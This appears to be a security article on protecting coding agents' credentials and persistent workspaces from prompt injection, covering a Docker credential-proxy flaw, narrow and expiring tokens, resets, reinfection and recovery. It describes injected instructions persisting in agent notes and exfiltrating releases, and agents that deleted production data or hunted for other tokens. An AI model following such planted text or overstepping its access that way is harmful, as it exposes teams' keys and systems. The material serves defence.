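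In Claude Code's auto mode, which runs without asking the user for approval, a second model reviews each proposed action. Pluto cites a figure that 5.7% of synthetic data theft attempts got past Claude Code's safety layers. Pluto couldn't tell whether Managed Agents had anything equivalent, although the model itself refused the injections Pluto tried.

Vaults can also create a confused deputy between colleagues. According to a warning in Anthropic's console, anyone with access to the workspace's API key can use any credential stored there. If Alice saves her Notion token in a vault, Bob can start a session that names her vault, and his agent will be able to read her pages. hi120ki recommends keeping ordinary users out of the console and has published an interface where they can register only their own credentials.

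All these settings date from the first month of a beta, and Pluto warned that they might change. Anyone setting up an agent now should check their own environment's network and approval settings instead of assuming that these defaults still apply.

### An approval that Docker recorded but did not enforce

A proxy protects a key only if it sends the key to the right place. Between versions 0.43.0 and 0.55.0, Docker Sandboxes could send a key to an attacker.

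When a developer first runs a third-party kit, Docker prompts them to choose which credentials the kit may use and which domains may receive them, then saves the answer for later runs. In the affected versions, the proxy did not check the destination against the saved list on those later runs. Approval to send the Anthropic key to Anthropic's address therefore allowed the key to go to any address the kit specified.

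An attacker could exploit this by publishing a useful kit, or taking over an existing one, and waiting for developers to approve it. The attacker would then release an update that changes the destination to their own server. The next time a developer launched the kit, Docker's proxy would put the real key into a request and send it to that server. The attacker would receive the key even though Docker had kept its promise that the agent in the sandbox would never hold it.

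In Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, Peyton Kennedy reports that the attack needs only one honest approval. According to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026), the developer would see no new prompt, and the security logs did not record that the proxy had added a key to the request. A developer who checked the logs afterwards would have had little reason for suspicion.

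The flaw affected 13 services that shared the same code. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* lists them as Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. The demonstration used a test Anthropic key, and PCQuest notes that the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

Docker rated the flaw 5.6 out of 10 (medium severity). Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) reproduces that rating and lists no other. The score reflects that an attack requires the developer to have already approved the service and then to launch the altered kit. Docker also rated the loss of secrecy as high, but counted no effect on systems beyond the sandbox software. This seems generous, because an attacker would steal a GitHub token to use it on GitHub.

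Docker released the fix in version 0.55.0 on November 30, 2026. The proxy now sends a key only to domains that the developer has approved, with separate lists for API keys and OAuth tokens. If an updated kit requests a new domain, Docker prompts the developer for approval again. When nobody can respond, as in an automated job, a kit with no saved approval starts without the credential. About four weeks earlier, in version 0.51.0, Docker had stopped the proxy from inserting custom secrets that have no destination host.

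The logs don't show for certain whether a key leaked, so a developer who ran third-party kits on an affected version should check each provider's usage records and revoke any valuable key even if those records look normal.

### How the methods compare

The table compares the ways of supplying a key. "Afterwards" means once the session is over and the container can no longer reach the key or the proxy. A new session in the same workspace doesn't count. If the stranger's line is still in the notes file on Tuesday morning, the proxy will add the token to Tuesday's requests too.

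| How the container gets access | Prevents copying? | Prevents misuse during the session? | Prevents misuse afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw key in a variable or file | No | No | No, until the key expires or someone revokes it |
| Raw key present only during setup | Yes, unless setup code copies it or leaves it on disk | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Machine role, with temporary keys from the metadata service | No | No | Partly: a copied key works until it expires |
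| Forwarded SSH helper | Yes | No | Mostly: changes already made remain, including any new keys |
| Proxy that adds the key to every request to an approved host | Yes, unless a service repeats the key or the proxy sends it to the wrong host | No | Mostly: changes already made remain, including any new keys |
| Proxy that also limits paths and methods, or waits for a person's approval | Yes, with the same exceptions | Partly: permitted or carelessly approved requests still go through | Mostly: fewer harmful changes get through, but those that do remain |

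## How narrow and short-lived can a key be made?

A credential proxy keeps the team's repository token out of the container, but the agent can still use it for anything that both the token's permissions and the proxy's rules allow. Narrowing the token's permissions limits what a hijacked agent can do, and shortening its lifetime limits how long anyone who copies it can use it.

An operator can limit a credential in six ways.

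| Limit | Example | What a thief could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Read files but not change or delete them | Copy every file the key can read |
| Resource | One repository, or one storage bucket (a named store of files in the cloud) | Anything the key permits there |
| Duration | Expires after an hour | Act within the hour |
| Holder | Works only together with a private key | Use it from wherever the private key is |
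| Spending | At most $20 of cloud costs a day | Steal or delete data, which costs very little |
| Number of uses | Twenty requests | Choose the twenty most harmful requests |

Most large services let an operator choose which actions and resources a key covers and when it expires. Spending limits usually apply to a whole account instead of one key, and many cloud budgets only send a warning. Even a code host's token can incur charges. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, one permission lets a token make requests to Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, and requests beyond the user's allowance cost extra.

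Limits on how many times a key can be used are still mostly a research idea. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works related to agents that keep state, describes a proposal to cap unauthorised operations by count instead of by time. An agent can make thousands of requests in an hour, and with a cap on count the potential damage doesn't depend on how fast it works.

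### Rewriting the team's two keys

If the team's repository token is a classic GitHub personal access token, it can reach every repository its owner can. GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens let the owner choose particular repositories and set each permission separately. The team's agent needs write access to `contents` (to push code) and `pull_requests`. It doesn't need `administration`, so the team leaves that out, and GitHub should then refuse if the agent follows the stranger's instruction to make the repository public or add a deploy key.

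(GitHub also deletes a deploy key when someone deletes the personal access token that created it. If the stranger had already added one, the team could remove it by deleting the old token, but not just by giving the agent a new one.)

None of these permissions can be limited to a single branch, so a team that wants the agent to write to only one branch has to use the repository's own rules. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* explains that a repository can restrict who creates, updates or deletes branches whose names match a pattern, and can exempt chosen people, teams or apps. The team could restrict every branch except the agent's and exempt its own developers.

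The agent needs its own identity, because an agent using a personal access token acts as the person who created it. If that person is exempt from the rules, so is the agent. A GitHub App avoids this problem by giving the software its own identity.

A simpler rule requires a pull request before anything reaches the main branch. An agent with write access could still open a pull request and merge it itself, unless the team also requires at least one approval. On paid plans, private repositories can also block pushes that change chosen files. Blocking changes to AGENTS.md would stop a poisoned copy from spreading to colleagues through the repository, but it wouldn't remove the copy in the container.

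For the cloud key, suppose the agent needs only test data from one bucket, and the team moves deployment to a separate job that runs after a person approves the code. The agent's new key can then read that bucket and do nothing else. The table compares what a thief could do with each pair of keys, assuming the broad ones came from an administrator.

| What the thief wants to do | With the two broad keys | With the two narrow keys |
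|---|---|---|
| Read private code | In every repository the administrator can open | In one repository, including its history |
| Change the code that customers run | Yes | Only if a reviewer approves the change |
| Make a private repository public | Yes | No |
| Run code in the team's automated tests | Yes | Yes, if the tests run on the agent's branch |
| Read stored files | In every bucket | In one bucket |
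| Delete the production environment | Yes | No |
| Start servers at the team's expense | Yes | No |

The automated tests that run on pushed code often have their own keys, so a thief who pushes code to the agent's branch might get access that the agent's token never had.

### The service has to enforce the limit

A limit works only if the service that receives the key enforces it. PocketOS's founder meant his Railway token only for web domains, but the token's scope never included that limit. Similarly, GitHub's form for creating a token has an optional description field, but writing "read only" there doesn't restrict the token.

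The service must also verify a key's scope on every request. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) attributes part of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to a package proxy that did not properly verify a token's scope.

### How a container gets a key it doesn't store

The team could give the container a narrow cloud key as a file, but the file would then end up in every snapshot. With workload identity federation, the container proves which container it is and receives a short-lived token in return. exe.dev's *GCP Workload Identity Federation* describes this for the virtual machines that exe.dev hosts, and recommends it instead of storing Google Cloud keys on them. In outline, it works like this:

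1. Once, in advance, the team tells the cloud provider which platform's identity tokens to trust and which service account (a cloud identity for software) they may lead to.
2. When the agent needs access, a program in the container asks the platform for an identity token. This is a short-lived signed statement of whose container it is.
3. The program sends the identity token to the cloud provider's token service.
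4. The token service checks the signature, the issuer and the expiry time against the team's rules, then returns a short-lived access token.
5. The program uses the access token to read the bucket.

The container never stores a long-lived cloud key. CrewAI, which runs groups of agents for companies, does something similar. At the start of each run, it fetches an identity token for the customer's organisation and writes a configuration file for Google's software. A file of this kind normally contains no key, only directions for getting a token, so a stolen copy is of little use elsewhere. But if an identity token names only the organisation, the cloud provider can't use it to give one agent less access than another.

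*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is a general standard for exchanging one token for another. The requester sends the token it already has, called the subject token, and can name the service it wants to use and the scope it needs. The reply contains a new token and normally its lifetime in seconds. In the standard's worked example, the new token lasts one minute.

The requester should also prove its own identity. Otherwise, as Jones and colleagues warn, anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others.

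The standard distinguishes two ways of acting for someone else, impersonation and delegation. An agent's requests look like the developer's own under impersonation, while a delegation token can identify both the developer and the agent. Delegation therefore gives the team more useful records after an incident, when it needs to know which of the two deleted something.

### Reducing a broad token before passing it on

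If the available token permits too much, a program outside the container can exchange it for a narrower one. Google Cloud's *Credential Access Boundaries overview* gives the example of a company with a service account that can open all of the company's storage buckets. To give one customer access, the company creates a token for that account and applies a boundary that limits it to that customer's bucket.

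According to Google, a broker with broad access usually passes short-lived tokens with reduced permissions to the program that needs them. The broker has to be outside the team's container because exchanging the original token for a reduced one normally leaves the original valid, and an agent that could read it would still have broad access.

Google Cloud's *Create a downscoped short-lived credential* describes a method that works only for Cloud Storage. For other services, Google suggests using several service accounts with different roles, which adds identities to manage.

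A request for a reduced token can still ask for too much. Under the OAuth standard, a request that names several scopes and several services asks for every combination of them. If the team's broker asks for reading and writing on both the test data and the backups, it requests

{read, write} × {test data, backups} = 4 rights

One of the four permissions lets the agent write to the backups, which it may not need to do. A separate request for each of the two services would avoid granting that permission.

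### Tying a token to its holder

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies an alternative to bearer tokens in which a copied token is useless by itself.

A program creates a private key and a matching public key. When it requests a token, it signs a proof with the private key, and the token service ties the new token to the public key. For each later request, the program signs a new proof that covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token (a short value computed from it). The receiving service refuses the request unless the proof matches the public key tied to the token. Someone who finds only the token in an old transcript can't produce a valid proof.

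This protects against stray copies much better than against hostile code in the container. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that such code can get new proofs signed while the program is online, even if it can't copy the private key. It may also be able to prepare proofs with future dates and steal them along with the token. A service can prevent that by requiring each proof to include a recent value that the attacker couldn't have predicted.

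If the private key is a file in a persistent workspace, a snapshot of the workspace contains both the key and any saved token, and anyone who copies the snapshot can use them together. The private key therefore has to be kept somewhere the snapshot doesn't cover, such as in a signing helper outside the container.

The team can't add this protection unless the service supports it. GitHub, for example, tells developers to send app tokens as ordinary bearer tokens.

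### A 90-day key and a one-hour token

Suppose the agent prints its environment variables on Monday at noon, and the output contains a new 90-day key and a new one-hour token. If R is the time left before a credential expires and D is the time until the team revokes it, a stolen copy works for

exposure = min(R, D)

| When the team revokes both | Exposure of the 90-day key | Exposure of the one-hour token |
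|---|---|---|
| After 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| After 1 day | 1 day | 1 hour |
| After 30 days | 30 days | 1 hour |
| Never | 90 days | 1 hour |

If nobody notices the leak, a 90-day key is exposed for 2,160 times as long as a one-hour token. If each leaks at a random point in its life, the key has 45 days left on average and the token has 30 minutes, which is the same ratio. If the team notices within minutes, the token's short lifetime makes no difference.

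A key can do serious harm even if it is exposed only briefly. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and a thief with a program waiting for new keys could do a lot in an hour. A short lifetime helps most with copies that nobody finds until later, and a persistent workspace produces plenty of those. Someone who searched the old logs in August could still use the key in Monday's transcript, but the token in that transcript would have stopped working by Tuesday morning.

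Ninety days isn't the worst case either. GitHub allows fine-grained tokens that never expire, unless the organisation has set a maximum lifetime.

### When the container can request new tokens

An attacker whose instruction is still in the container doesn't need to keep a copy of the token, because the agent will request a new one every time the old one expires.

GitHub issues tokens for its apps that expire after an hour, and its software kits request replacements automatically. That is convenient for a long task, but it means that expiry doesn't interrupt an attacker who is working through the agent. If the stranger's line stays in the notes file for 90 days, the stranger can have one-hour tokens in use on every one of those days. For someone acting from inside the container, this is about as good as a 90-day key. If A is the time during which the attacker can act through the container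 and T is the lifetime of each token, the attacker's access can last as long as

A + T

When T is one hour and A is 90 days, shortening T to one minute hardly changes the total. To reduce it much, the team has to shorten A or stop the renewals.

A token's short lifetime gives little protection if the container also holds a longer-lived key that can create new tokens. A GitHub App, for example, gets its one-hour tokens by signing a request with a private key that lasts longer. If that private key is in the container, a thief can copy it and create tokens from anywhere until the team removes the key from the app. Workload identity federation is better because an attacker who loses access to the container can't request more identity tokens from the platform. Tokens already issued may still work until they expire, since revoking an identity token doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens exchanged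 for it.

Refresh tokens, whose only purpose is to obtain new access tokens, can cause the same problem. Jones and colleagues expect a service not to issue one when the requester exchanges one temporary credential for another, but they allow one for work that continues after the user has left. An agent that runs overnight fits that description well. If its refresh token is saved in the workspace, the team again has a long-lived key on disk.

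Having something outside the container decide when renewal stops would be safer. The team could have a broker issue tokens only after a person starts a task, and for at most four hours. Ding and colleagues describe a related protocol for agents that start other agents, in which a helper agent's authority expires within a fixed time after its parent stops sending signals. The aim is to prevent the helper from continuing after its operator shuts down the parent.

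Neither arrangement would protect the team if someone started an ordinary task while the stranger's line was in the notes file, because the broker would issue the tokens as usual. The team would then have to rely mostly on the tokens' narrow scope for protection.

### Permissions that outlast their reason

Suppose that in March the team lets the agent write to a second repository so it can move some old code. The agent finishes in April, but nobody removes the permission. In August, the agent can still change that repository, and so can anyone who hijacks the agent.

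Ding and colleagues use the term "permission drift" for cases where a token outlasts the consent that justified it, or where an agent reuses a scope that the operator granted for a different operation.

Even if an agent's tokens expire every hour, it can keep getting new ones after its task closes, because the permission behind them is still in place. The permission itself needs an end date, or someone has to remove it when the task closes.

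Automatic cleanup may not catch a token's unused access to a repository. GitHub removes personal access tokens that nobody has used for a year, but the team's agent uses its token every morning, which counts as use even if the agent hasn't touched the second repository since April. A personal token also stops working when its owner loses access to the resource, which helps if the developer who made the token leaves the team.

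Permissions recorded in the agent's notes can also broaden over time. Ding and colleagues give the example of an agent that gradually comes to treat a user's preference for fast checkout as permission to buy things without confirmation. Similarly, a note that the team was happy to skip review for one typo could become a general rule that small fixes don't need review. GitHub's branch rules would still apply, so they are a better place for the limit than the agent's instructions.

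Only 72 of the 435 works in the survey by Ding and colleagues deal with authority, meaning what permits a stored item to influence an action. They found almost no work on expiring a token when the authority behind it lapses. They call the counts scoping estimates, and a survey of research papers can miss tools that companies already use. GitHub's expiry settings are one such tool, but they work by date, regardless of whether the task is over.

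### NIST's open questions

It isn't settled whether an agent should have one lasting identity or a new one for each task. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public about this in a 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It also asked whether agent identities should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys.

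A task-based identity would help with the team's permission problem, because access to the second repository could end with the identity. But it would make records harder to follow across a month of work in the same container, unless every temporary identity were linked to the same agent.

NIST published the paper on February 5, 2026, and labels it a draft. It outlines a potential project to demonstrate how organisations can identify and authorise agents, and the public could comment until April 2, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls*. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a talk about NIST's next steps scheduled for November 10, 2026. A team that wants to limit its agent's keys now has to work from general standards such as OAuth and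 from its providers' documentation.

### Are narrow keys worth the trouble?

One objection to narrow keys is that they take time to administer and make tasks fail. Standards and documentation lend this some support. Fett and colleagues write that limiting each token to one service has proven "prohibitively cumbersome for many deployments". They give no figures and were arguing for their own alternative, but they work in the field and have presumably seen such projects fail.

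According to GitHub's documentation, a fine-grained token can't access GitHub Packages, work across several organisations, or contribute to a public repository where the user isn't a member. If the team's agent has to download a private package from GitHub Packages, someone may well replace its narrow token with a classic one, and the agent can then reach every repository the token's owner can. GitHub says it is working to close these gaps. It also limits each user to 50 fine-grained tokens, so anyone creating one by hand for every task would soon reach the limit.

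Automation removes some of this work. An app can request a new token for each task and name the repositories and permissions it needs. The team has to remember to name them, because by default the token gets everything the app has. For people who create tokens by hand, GitHub offers links that fill in the form, including one for updating code and opening a pull request. Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with other identity providers* presents federation as a way to have fewer credentials to replace regularly. The team still has to write the trust rules, but only once instead of every 90 days.

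The concern about failed tasks is harder to answer, because nobody seems to have published data on how often narrower keys make agents fail. A failure can also cause harm. At PocketOS, a failed credential led the agent to search for another token. A narrow key could make such a search more likely, because the service will refuse more requests. A team therefore has to remove other keys from the workspace before narrowing the ones the agent uses.

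A team could start with narrow permissions, record every refusal for a week or two, and add a permission only when a person agrees that the task needs it. Some tasks would fail at first. I expect the cloud key to cause the fewest failures, since an agent that only reads test data from one bucket has little reason to request other access.

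## What does resetting the workspace remove, and what comes back?

Narrow keys limit what the stranger's line can do, but the line stays in the notes file until someone removes it. Deleting it by hand is enough only if the agent saved nothing else from the bug report, which the team usually can't know. The team may therefore prefer a reset, which returns some or all of the workspace to an earlier or clean state.

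### Five kinds of reset

The most thorough reset rebuilds the container from a verified image without restoring any old files. Here, "verified" means that the team built the image from reviewed instructions and has checked that its contents haven't changed since.

| | New conversation | Process restart | New container, old volume | Return to a snapshot | Rebuild from a verified image, no old files |
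|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | Stay | Stay | Stay if they are on the volume | Return as of the snapshot | Gone, unless the repository contains them |
| Startup code | Stays | Stays and runs again | Stays if it is on the volume | Returns as of the snapshot | Gone, unless the repository contains it |
| Background jobs | Keep running | Stop, unless startup code or a scheduler restarts them | Stop, with the same exception | Resume if the snapshot includes memory; otherwise stop, with the same exception | Stop |
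| Cached packages | Stay | Stay | Stay if they are on the volume | Return as of the snapshot | Gone, but the same bad package may download again |
| Leaked keys | Saved copies stay; the key works | Copies on disk stay; the key works | Copies on the volume stay; the key works | Copies in the snapshot return; the key works | Local copies go; the key works |
| Changes to outside services | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |

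A new conversation removes the least. Many of Xie and colleagues' attacks survived exactly this reset.

Rewinding a conversation to an earlier turn may not completely remove the deleted turns. The software that runs a model can save time by keeping a KV cache of intermediate results for text it has already processed. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) shows that a harness can roll a conversation back correctly while the model still uses cached results from before the rollback. A team that runs its own model server would have to check this cache as well.

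Restarting a process removes settings that exist only in memory. The Japanese technology site @IT describes an attack on the code editor Cursor (fixed in version 2.3) that changed `PAGER`, the variable that sets which program displays Git's output. The normally harmless command `git branch` then ran the attacker's code. Restarting the shell would undo the change, unless the attacker had also added it to a startup file.

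Replacing the container removes that startup file too, unless it is on a volume or in another folder that outlives the container. Removing one of Docker's local sandboxes deletes the virtual machine and everything inside it, but not a project folder shared from the user's computer. Git hooks, scripts that Git runs at set events, can survive in that folder. As @IT points out, a malicious hook doesn't show up in `git diff`, the command most developers would use to look for changes.

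### Monday's text and Tuesday's snapshot

Suppose the agent reads the bug report on Monday and adds the stranger's server to its notes. On Tuesday night the platform takes a snapshot. On Wednesday the agent publishes a release and uploads a second copy to that server. On Friday a developer sees an unfamiliar address in the network records.

If the team restored Tuesday's snapshot, everything the agent saved on Wednesday and Thursday would disappear, but Monday's line would come back. The container would seem fine until the next release, when the agent would upload a copy to the stranger again.

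The team needs a snapshot from before Monday's session, and restoring one would delete a week of uncommitted work. That snapshot is clean only if the attack began on Monday. The team found the line on Friday, which shows only that it was added by then. The agent's transcript can show when the agent wrote the line. The file's modification date is weaker evidence, because any program that can edit the file can also change its date.

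There may be no clean snapshot. If the platform saves the disk each time the agent stops and keeps only the latest copy, a reset on Friday can only restore Thursday's copy, which may already be compromised.

Restoring an old snapshot also brings back old software, without the security fixes installed later. The team may not be able to avoid this by loading the snapshot onto a newer image. According to Google Cloud's *Manage snapshots*, its agent sandboxes can't restore a snapshot if the new sandbox uses a different container image or if an upgrade has changed the runtime version.

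### How a clean container is reinfected

The repository is probably the most common way for text to return, because every rebuild copies it. Anthropic gives each new Claude Code cloud session a fresh machine, but the repository's `CLAUDE.md`, hooks, skills and MCP settings all arrive with the code. If the agent committed the stranger's line and a colleague merged it, every fresh machine starts with the line. An unmerged branch can bring it back too, when someone asks an agent to continue the work there. (Hooks in the hidden folder `.git/hooks` are an exception, since Git doesn't copy them when it clones a repository.)

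The bug report is still in the team's public repository, so if the team rebuilds the container and asks the agent to finish Monday's fix, the agent will read the stranger's instruction again.

Old text can also return as conversation history. When a Claude Code cloud session has been idle for some time, Anthropic reclaims its machine. A user who reopens the session gets a fresh machine with the old conversation. Claude Code also tells the model which background commands stopped, so that the user can ask for them again. If the user asks the model to restart everything, it could restart a command the attacker wanted.

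Resetting the container does not affect an external memory, such as a database that the agent searches. Deleting the bad entry from that memory may not be enough. Ding and colleagues warn that a deleted record can survive in something derived from it, such as a summary. Settings can also come back from a user's account. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, lets users upload personal configuration for its cloud sessions, so a poisoned skill or hook in that configuration could reach each new sandbox.

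One container can also compromise others through a shared folder. Docker's *Share agent skills* describes an experimental store of skills that remains after a local sandbox is deleted and is loaded by new sandboxes by default. Sandboxes can normally only read the store, but one with write access can change a skill that all the others use. Rebuilding a single sandbox wouldn't remove a harmful skill from the store. The user would have to delete the skill or run `sbx reset`, which clears the whole store.

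In August 2026, Docker still gave sandboxes write access to the store by default. It has since made read-only access the default, but the change doesn't affect existing sandboxes. A sandbox created that summer can presumably still edit everyone's skills until its owner recreates it.

A rebuild can also start from a snapshot taken after the compromise. Cursor's *Cloud Agent Builds* describes regular rebuilds of the machines Cursor's hosted agents start from. Each build clones the repositories, installs their dependencies and saves the disk. But the base can be a snapshot a user saved earlier, and the installation may run on top of a disk prepared by an earlier build. If either contains a poisoned startup file, a successful rebuild copies the file to every new agent.

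An agent asked to clean up its own workspace may leave malicious instructions behind. In case studies by Gadgil and colleagues, agents that edited their memory files in response to an attack sometimes removed the malicious text and sometimes moved risky instructions into files treated as more trustworthy in later sessions. Some models refused an instruction but left it in memory, where a weaker model might later follow it.

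### What current products keep

Products differ widely in how long they keep old state and how much of it the user can delete. Mistral's *Limits and lifecycle* describes the simplest rule, which is that the sandbox disappears when the session ends. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* describes snapshots that can last for months, while Docker's *Use cloud sandboxes* says sandboxes expire after an hour by default. The table gives the rules that Mistral, Cursor, Docker, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published in 2026.

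| Product | What the platform deletes, and when | What remains | What the user can clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code cloud sessions (Anthropic) | The machine, after a period of inactivity; the setup snapshot, after about seven days | Conversation history | The session; the setup snapshot, by changing the setup script or allowed hosts |
| Codex cloud tasks (OpenAI) | Cached container state, within 12 hours | Pull requests | The cache, with a "Reset cache" button |
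| Hosted sandboxes for developers (OpenAI) | Possibly the sandbox, after an hour without activity or keep-alive signals | Copies of output files | The session and its sandbox |
| Cloud Agents (Cursor) | Disk snapshots, after 90 days without use | Conversation history, indefinitely by default | The conversation, but not the snapshots |
| Vibe Code Web (Mistral) | The sandbox, when the session ends: at most 24 hours, or three hours of waiting for a reply | Branches, commits, pull requests and session history | Branches and pull requests, on GitHub |
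| Cloud sandboxes (Docker) | Sandboxes that can't resume, after an hour by default | Resumable sandboxes, in a stopped state | The user chooses the expiry time and action |
| Sandbox snapshots (Google Cloud) | A snapshot, at the expiry time set for it | Snapshots that haven't expired | Any snapshot |

An expiry time based on inactivity doesn't help much with an agent that works every day. Cursor's 90-day limit restarts each time an agent starts from the snapshot, so the example team's snapshot would never expire. The team couldn't delete it on request either, and deleting the conversation would leave it in place. At OpenAI, a connected sandbox receives keep-alive signals even between the user's requests, so the hour starts only when both the requests and the signals have stopped.

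These rules also change without the operator doing anything. In August 2026, Cursor deleted unused snapshots after 30 days. It now deletes them after 90, so a security plan written that month would be out of date. This is a good reason for operators to delete old state themselves where the product allows it.

### How often to reset

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how the time between resets affects the number of compromised sessions. Suppose each session has a probability p of admitting an injection that lasts, and the team resets the workspace completely after every n sessions. Let q = 1 − p, the chance that a session admits nothing. The kth session after a reset is unaffected only if it and every session since the reset admitted nothing, which has probability q^k. Averaging the chance of being affected over all n sessions gives

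average share affected = 1 − (q + q² + … + q^n)/n = 1 − q(1 − q^n)/(n(1 − q))

With p = 1%, the results are as follows.

| Sessions between resets (n) | For one session each working day | Average share of sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daily | 1.0% |
| 5 | Weekly | 3.0% |
| 10 | Every two weeks | 5.3% |
| 20 | Every four weeks | 9.9% |
| 100 | Every 20 weeks | 37.2% |

Resetting more often never brings the share of affected sessions below p, because an injection can still affect the session in which it arrives. Making injections rarer can reduce the share as much as resetting more often. If p fell to 0.1%, a team that reset every 100 sessions would have about 4.9% of its sessions affected, slightly less than a team with p = 1% that reset every 10.

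The model assumes that sessions are independent, that nothing reinfects a clean workspace, and that no injection lapses by itself. All three assumptions are doubtful. An attacker may file several bug reports in one week, so bad sessions can cluster. Wang and colleagues found that some stored rules lose their effect, so the model slightly overestimates the risk. Reinfection is the more serious problem, because if an injection reaches the repository and nobody removes it, later sessions start with it however often the team resets. Nobody has measured p for a real team, and a session counts as affected even if the language model ignores the stored text. I would use the table to compare reset schedules, not to predict how many sessions an attacker will reach.

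Single-use build machines are a precedent for resetting after every session. Many software teams run automated builds and tests on machines that exist for one job, so a bad package in one job can't leave a startup file for the next. NVIDIA's sandboxing software, OpenShell, can do something similar for agents by deleting a sandbox as soon as the agent's command finishes. OpenShell supplies credentials when it creates the sandbox and removes them when it deletes the sandbox.

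Build jobs aren't perfectly isolated from each other either. Teams often cache downloaded packages for later jobs to reuse, and one job can change the repository that the next one starts from. The comparison is also limited because the team's agent has a reason to keep notes, while a build job normally doesn't need to remember anything.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* suggests either using a new sandbox for each task or destroying and rebuilding a longer-lived one on a schedule, such as weekly for a virtual machine. It focuses mainly on what builds up in an old sandbox, including cached credentials, code from earlier projects and scripts that an attacker could reuse. A weekly rebuild would limit this buildup even if nobody had injected anything.

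### What a reset costs

A reset deletes useful state along with harmful state, and most of the agent systems that Mastouri and colleagues studied need to keep state. For a coding agent, the obvious drawbacks are repeated setup and lost work.

In a forum thread called *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, a developer complained that setting up an Elixir project often took 13 minutes or longer, even when the agent had only a few lines to change. At 13 minutes each, daily resets would take 65 minutes over a five-day week, 52 more than a single weekly reset. In the model above, switching from weekly to daily resets would lower the share of affected sessions from 3.0% to 1.0%. Some teams would accept the extra time for an agent with access to production, but probably not for one that only edits a public website.

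Platforms can avoid most of that waiting by preparing a clean machine in advance, as Cursor does with its builds, so that the agent starts with its packages already installed. The team still has to keep the setup instructions up to date. If a build fails, agents keep using the last one that worked.

Rebuilding a workspace may not bring back uncommitted work. In *Cloud Agent running for >1 hour just disappeared*, a Cursor user called durden described a bulk import that vanished when its virtual machine failed. The company restored the conversation and rebuilt the machine from a snapshot, but the running import and all uncommitted files were lost. Another of durden's agents lost its machine twice on July 6. A Cursor employee replied that only committed and pushed work was guaranteed to survive.

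Those were accidents, but they weaken the case against planned resets, because anyone who keeps a week of uncommitted work in a hosted container can already lose it without warning. If the agent pushes its work to a branch every evening and saves its progress on long jobs, a planned reset destroys much less work. The job also has to record what it has sent to other systems. Otherwise, an import that restarts from the beginning may create every customer record twice.

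### A recovery order

If the team finds the stranger's line on Friday, it should do five things in this order.

1. Stop the agent, along with any schedule that could restart it. While the agent runs, it can upload more code or request new tokens as fast as the team revokes old ones. It is better to pause the container or cut off its network than to delete it, because deletion destroys evidence. This isn't possible everywhere. When Mistral launched Vibe Code Web, users had no way to stop a session by hand, so a team would have had to withdraw its GitHub access instead.

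2. Revoke the keys at the services that issued them, since a thief with a copy doesn't need the agent. The team should include every key the container could reach and any that the agent created. If two people are available, one can do this while the other stops the agent.

3. Preserve the evidence. The team needs the disk, the agent's transcripts, the network records and the logs from GitHub and the cloud provider to find out when the attack began and what it changed. This comes after revocation because copying a disk takes time, and a thief could use the keys meanwhile. But it can't wait long, since some sandboxes expire after an hour. The copy should be somewhere that no agent can start from it, because it still contains the stranger's line.

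4. Rebuild from a verified image. By now the team should know which snapshots, branches and shared skills to avoid. It also has to check that the rebuild really happened. In the forum thread *Managing Cloud Agent environments*, a Cursor user had updated the file that defines the container, but the setup page kept restoring an older snapshot. Cursor also keeps using the previous build if a new one fails, and its scheduled check skips the rebuild if the code, configuration and secrets haven't changed. After an attack, either could leave agents starting from the infected disk. The team can start a build by hand and then compare its identifier with the one that the next agent run records.

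5. Restore only data that someone has checked. The team can recover reviewed code from the repository and copy a few useful facts into a new notes file. It should leave behind startup files, installed packages and old conversations, since these are hard to check and mostly easy to replace. The agent should get its new keys last. If it gets them before the files are clean, a line that the team missed can use them.

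Someone also has to find and undo any changes outside the container, such as a repository that the agent made public. Ding and colleagues argue that outside changes should stay traceable to the stored record that authorised them, but they call rollback the rarest capability in the systems they surveyed. The stranger will still have the release, and the team will probably have to read logs to match Monday's line with Wednesday's upload.

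## Can a workspace persist without everything in it being trusted?

Rebuilding the container removes the stranger's line, but it also removes what the agent has learned about the project. A team that wants to keep the agent's notes can instead limit how they affect its actions. Xie and colleagues describe limits on what may enter persistent state, when it may reach the model, and how much it may then influence what the agent does.

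### Files the agent can't change

NVIDIA's red team says in its sandboxing guidance that an agent should never be able to change its own configuration, including instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, hooks, skills and MCP settings, even inside the project folder. The team also rules out letting a user approve such changes by clicking a button, so a person has to edit the files by hand.

The example team would therefore keep the developers' rules, such as where releases go, in AGENTS.md, which the agent could read but not change. The agent could still write what it finds out in a separate notes file.

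A harness can refuse a model's request to edit AGENTS.md, but in NVIDIA's Codex test a library wrote the file during the build. Once a command has started another program, the harness can't monitor or control what that program does. NVIDIA therefore wants the operating system to enforce such limits, because its controls apply to every program in the sandbox.

The rule also has to cover files that don't exist yet. The library created a new AGENTS.md, and according to NVIDIA, these files can be anywhere in a Codex container. On Linux, a program that can write to a folder can usually rename a read-only file there and put another in its place, so making the file read-only isn't enough.

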